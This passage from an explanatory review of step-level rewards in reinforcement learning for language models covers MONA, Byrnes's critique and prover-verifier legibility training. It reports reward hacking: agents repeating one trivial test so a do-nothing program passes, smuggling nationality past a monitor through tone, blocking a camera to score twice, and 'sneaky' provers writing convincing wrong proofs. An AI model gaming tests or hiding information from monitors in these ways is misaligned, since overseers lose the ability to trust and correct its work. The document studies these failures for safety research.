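| Chess, Llama (8 billion) | outcome and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | outcome only | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | outcome and claims | 76.3% | 90.5% |

For chess, the last column is the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest. For GSM8K, it is the share of calculations that were correct. All four models had learned the fixed format first. Before reinforcement learning, the chess model chose the move its analysis rated highest in 97.8% of positions, so training on the outcome alone largely disconnected its moves from its stated reasons.

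Checking the claims restored the connection but barely changed the number of right answers, so it is mainly useful when people need to rely on the reasoning, for example to audit a decision. If an agent has to cite a document for each claim, a program can check those claims in a similar way. But it is harder for a program to tell whether a passage supports a claim than whether a move captures a pawn.

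### When step rewards help

Step rewards can help more when an attempt contains both good and bad actions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, the judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns on the Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad. On each of the three shorter jobs, it rated at least 43% as good and no more than 12% as bad. Of the four jobs, the Fine Cut benefited least from the outcome reward and most from the step reward. This evidence is only suggestive, because the judge that rated the turns also supplied the step reward.

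Better steps must also be able to improve the result enough to matter. In the clinical diagnosis task, the best strategy earned 0.161 more than always taking the best single action without asking anything. In the dosing task, the difference was only 0.075, which may be why more careful questioning didn't help.

The most important difference is probably how closely the step reward follows the result. ProVer rewards only turns after which the agent succeeded more often. In the trailer experiment, the fixed reward was given for activity that looked useful, whether or not the agent finished. Training with it produced the worst of the trained agents when the reward wasn't removed in time, and the best of those that used rewards when it was.

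Step rewards that closely follow the result can still train an agent badly if the result undervalues rare cases. In a third clinical task, about renewing prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz started from an agent that had already learned from examples to question carefully. Reinforcement learning cut its questions from 2.8 per case to 1.3 with the outcome reward and 1.6 with the information credit. Average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431 and 0.415, respectively, but on the seven high-risk cases it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043. Each question reduced the reward in every case, while skipping one was dangerous in only a few.

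## Approving steps without rewarding their results: MONA and legibility training

Most research on step rewards aims at better results. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought gave a safety argument for supervising steps that applies even where the results get slightly worse. Lightman and colleagues relied on a version of this argument when they called process supervision safer.

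Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they reward a substitute, such as profit or user ratings, and training reinforces whatever behavior raises it. For a very capable system, the easiest way to raise it could be to tamper with how it is measured or corrupt the institutions that measure it. If developers instead reward a step only because people understand and endorse it, a step people would reject earns nothing, however well it would have worked.

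Stuhlmüller and Byun apply this to a system that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based version learns from the returns on its advice, while a process-based version learns to propose decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers sensible in advance. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many telescopes like it succeed. Process-based training also suits tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts over several decades.

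The two writers expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their results instead, because doing so nearly always improves whatever metric the developer tracks. The success of models such as DeepSeek-R1 has since proved them right.

### Endorsed steps and successful steps

Feedback on steps doesn't automatically provide this protection. A step that makes the final check easier to fool gets a higher Monte Carlo label because more continuations from it pass, even if no one would endorse the step.

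Training on labels based on people's judgments can also reward a step for its results, depending on how it adds up the labels. The step version of GRPO adds the scores of later steps to a step's own score, so it can reinforce a step that people dislike if that step leads to others that score highly.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that avoids both problems. The optimization is myopic because the model is trained on each step using only that step's reward. The approval is non-myopic because the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model.

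In a situation s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ × r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² × r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

where r is the reward, E is the expected value and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The later rewards drop out of the formula, so any foresight in the training signal has to come from the overseer's predictions.

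### A first step that sets up the second

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list. It first writes ten tests and then the program. A reviewer gives a reward of up to 0.1 for the tests, judging whether they are correct but not whether they cover the problem. The model then gets a second reward equal to the fraction of the tests that its program passes.

The model could write ten varied tests, of which its program would pass seven on average. Or it could write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order. A program that returns the list unchanged would pass all ten. With γ = 1, the calculation is:

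| First step | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | Ordinary return | MONA's reward for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the repeated test 0.3 more reward. The repeated test would still come out ahead, by 1.0 to 0.8, if the reviewer gave it nothing. Under MONA the two options earn the same reward, so the program's later success doesn't reinforce the trick. If the reviewer marked down repetition even slightly, training would discourage it. The second step still rewards programs that pass the tests, so the model can learn to program.

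A developer can implement MONA with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm by splitting each attempt into one-step episodes before the update. One of Gao and colleagues' remedies for padding had a similar effect on part of the reward. It gave each step PRM credit only for that step's own score, but every step still got credit for a right final answer.

Farquhar and colleagues used causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward but not later ones. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are jointly needed for the undeserved reward. MONA wouldn't stop a policy from writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or from writing the single stock sentence that earned full marks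 from the Qwen PRM.

### Three environments built for cheating

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback in each. In the first, the test-writing task, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and asking for incorrect solutions.

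After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times, along with a program that returned its input unchanged. Later its programs returned a constant. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training than the MONA agent but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. The reward also included a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, which typically totaled 0.2 to 1.0. Easy tests allowed shorter programs, so cheating probably had an even larger reward advantage than in the simplified example.

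In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. Another model monitors the summary and penalises references to nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

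The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor barely penalised either agent's summaries (less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In its summaries, the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

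The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment still shows that a summary can pass the monitor while carrying the information the monitor was meant to keep out.

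The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended solution uses one box. An agent can earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes in. To provide the approval, the researchers calculated the value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended.

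Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates for a neural-network version from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that had always cheated at the start. The agent already knew how to cheat, so MONA did more than keep it from discovering how.

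In a version solved by exact calculation, making the optimization look more steps ahead made cheating more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, there was a range of steps over which it succeeded without cheating.

All three environments are small, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would increase the agent's reward. They left a fourth out of the main results because agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning didn't cheat there either. In that environment, two agents bid in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to collude to keep prices low. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled into ordinary bidding under both methods.

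### When the approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on trying a step out. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen model, had it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the summary's approval. This is much like a Monte Carlo label whose continuations come from a separate model. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the frozen model's decisions.

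So the overseer has to judge whether a step looks good before anyone sees what it leads to. Having a different model finish the attempt isn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues say this requirement rules out Math-Shepherd's labels, among others.

An overseer can still look ahead in different ways. The most cautious overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. A less cautious overseer asks whether the step seems useful if the agent continues, and so only needs to be able to judge plans. The overseer can also delegate the prediction, for example to a prediction market. But traders in a market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid the approval up without explaining why. In the least cautious version, the overseer carries out the plan and scores the result, and MONA becomes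 ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath tried using trained models to give approval in Camera Dropbox. One model predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It probably just had not trained long enough to learn the task, since it had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original. The test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. MONA is supposed to prevent cheating even when no one detects it, but one of the models had learned from examples of that cheating.

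### Whether such training can compete

MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't optimise the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

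MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for a step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from there on, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, or a perfect imitation of the expert. It can choose the best step from the expert's point of view every time, even where the expert would have chosen another. In early 2025 the team nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, where they thought people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious damage.

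Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the trade-off is acceptable. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023, retitled in 2025), he discusses a version of the idea he learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky. In this version, the AI system thinks for a limited time without access to the outside world, then proposes an action. An auditor judges some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each judgment trains only the thinking since the previous proposal.

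Byrnes grants that this solves the intended problem. If a system succeeds at something harmful in the real world and nobody notices, that success doesn't reinforce the behaviour. Training still teaches the system to make proposals look better than they are, but he considers that much less dangerous than teaching it to seek power.

His main objection is that such a system might be unable to do anything significant. He compares it to an employee who writes each email believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge the email on its apparent merits. Even a lazy or selfish employee cares a little about what happens after sending an email, but the system would care only about how the email looks.

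He gives three reasons to expect poor work from it:

- The auditor lacks context. Suppose that a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. To recognise this as the one useful proposal among a thousand similar ones, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.
- The auditor can't tell what the system needs to find out. It may propose to buy a $225 laser safety standard to settle an uncertainty, when it already knows the answer. Training would reward requests for information that seem useful to the auditor, which may differ from the ones that would help the system.
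- Some good actions have reasons that people can't follow, as with move 37.

The MONA paper offers partial answers. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and the agent can explain its proposal, although explanations also give it new ways to mislead the overseer. During training, the overseer can put far more effort into a judgment than would be practical in use, even commissioning a research project. Developers can also extend the optimization horizon to a few steps, which usually improves performance but allows more cheating.

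These answers work better for some tasks than for others. A reader can often check a line of a proof from the lines before it, so approving steps without seeing their results loses little there. In a long engineering project, whether a step is good often depends on knowledge the agent picked up along the way, which the approver may lack. ProVer's experiments with tool-using agents also suggest that ignoring results makes training less effective, because testing a judge's suggestions produced better agents than using the judge's opinion as the reward. MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps, too few for missing context to become a problem.

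Byrnes also argues that approval doesn't determine which preferences a system develops. A system that thinks for a long time before each proposal gets better at planning, and it needs expectations about the future to predict the auditor's verdict. It could also develop preferences about that future. Training reinforces those preferences as long as they lead to proposals the auditor likes. They might conflict with the auditor's wishes only in a new situation, when it is too late to correct them.

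Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit. MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would create, but a model could still cheat over several steps for other reasons, such as a disposition from earlier training. Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn somewhat like human brains, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers he didn't look hard enough for.

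### Training solutions to be checkable

An overseer can only approve work that it can follow, and training on right answers can make the work harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to grade-school maths problems like those in GSM8K. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

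The team's remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. The strong model, called the prover, plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover it should write correct solutions that convince the weak model, the verifier. As the sneaky prover it should write incorrect solutions that are just as convincing. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in pretraining. Training alternates between two stages:

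1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to play both roles against the new verifier.

For each problem and role, the method subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. The table gives the rewards for a solution that scores 0.6 above the average and one below it.

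| Role | Final answer | Scores 0.6 above average | Scores below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | right | +0.6 | −1 |
| Helpful | wrong | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky | right | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky | wrong | +0.6 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets −1, which is less than a convincing wrong solution gets. This counterintuitive reward worked better than a more obvious one that gave the verifier's score to every solution with the right kind of answer for its role and a fixed penalty to the rest. The researchers suspect that under the obvious reward the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

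In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to go back to the question to find that mistake.

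The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only on right answers. People could check its solutions about as well as the original model's, and they became faster and more accurate from round to round, even though no human judgments went into the training. People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but the researchers warn that this finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

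The verifiers also became harder to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks the team tried succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, and the team suggests this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

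The method still needs an answer key, and the researchers tested it only on easy mathematics. It judges a solution correct by its final answer alone, so a solution with two errors that cancel counts as correct. A solution that is easy to check also may not describe how the model found the answer. More generally, training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning a worse guide to what the model does.

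Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a solution people can check. They also expect this to reduce the loss of accuracy they call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies this idea by training a solver purely for correctness, then holding it fixed while a "translator" model learns to rewrite its solutions in a form a weaker model can check.
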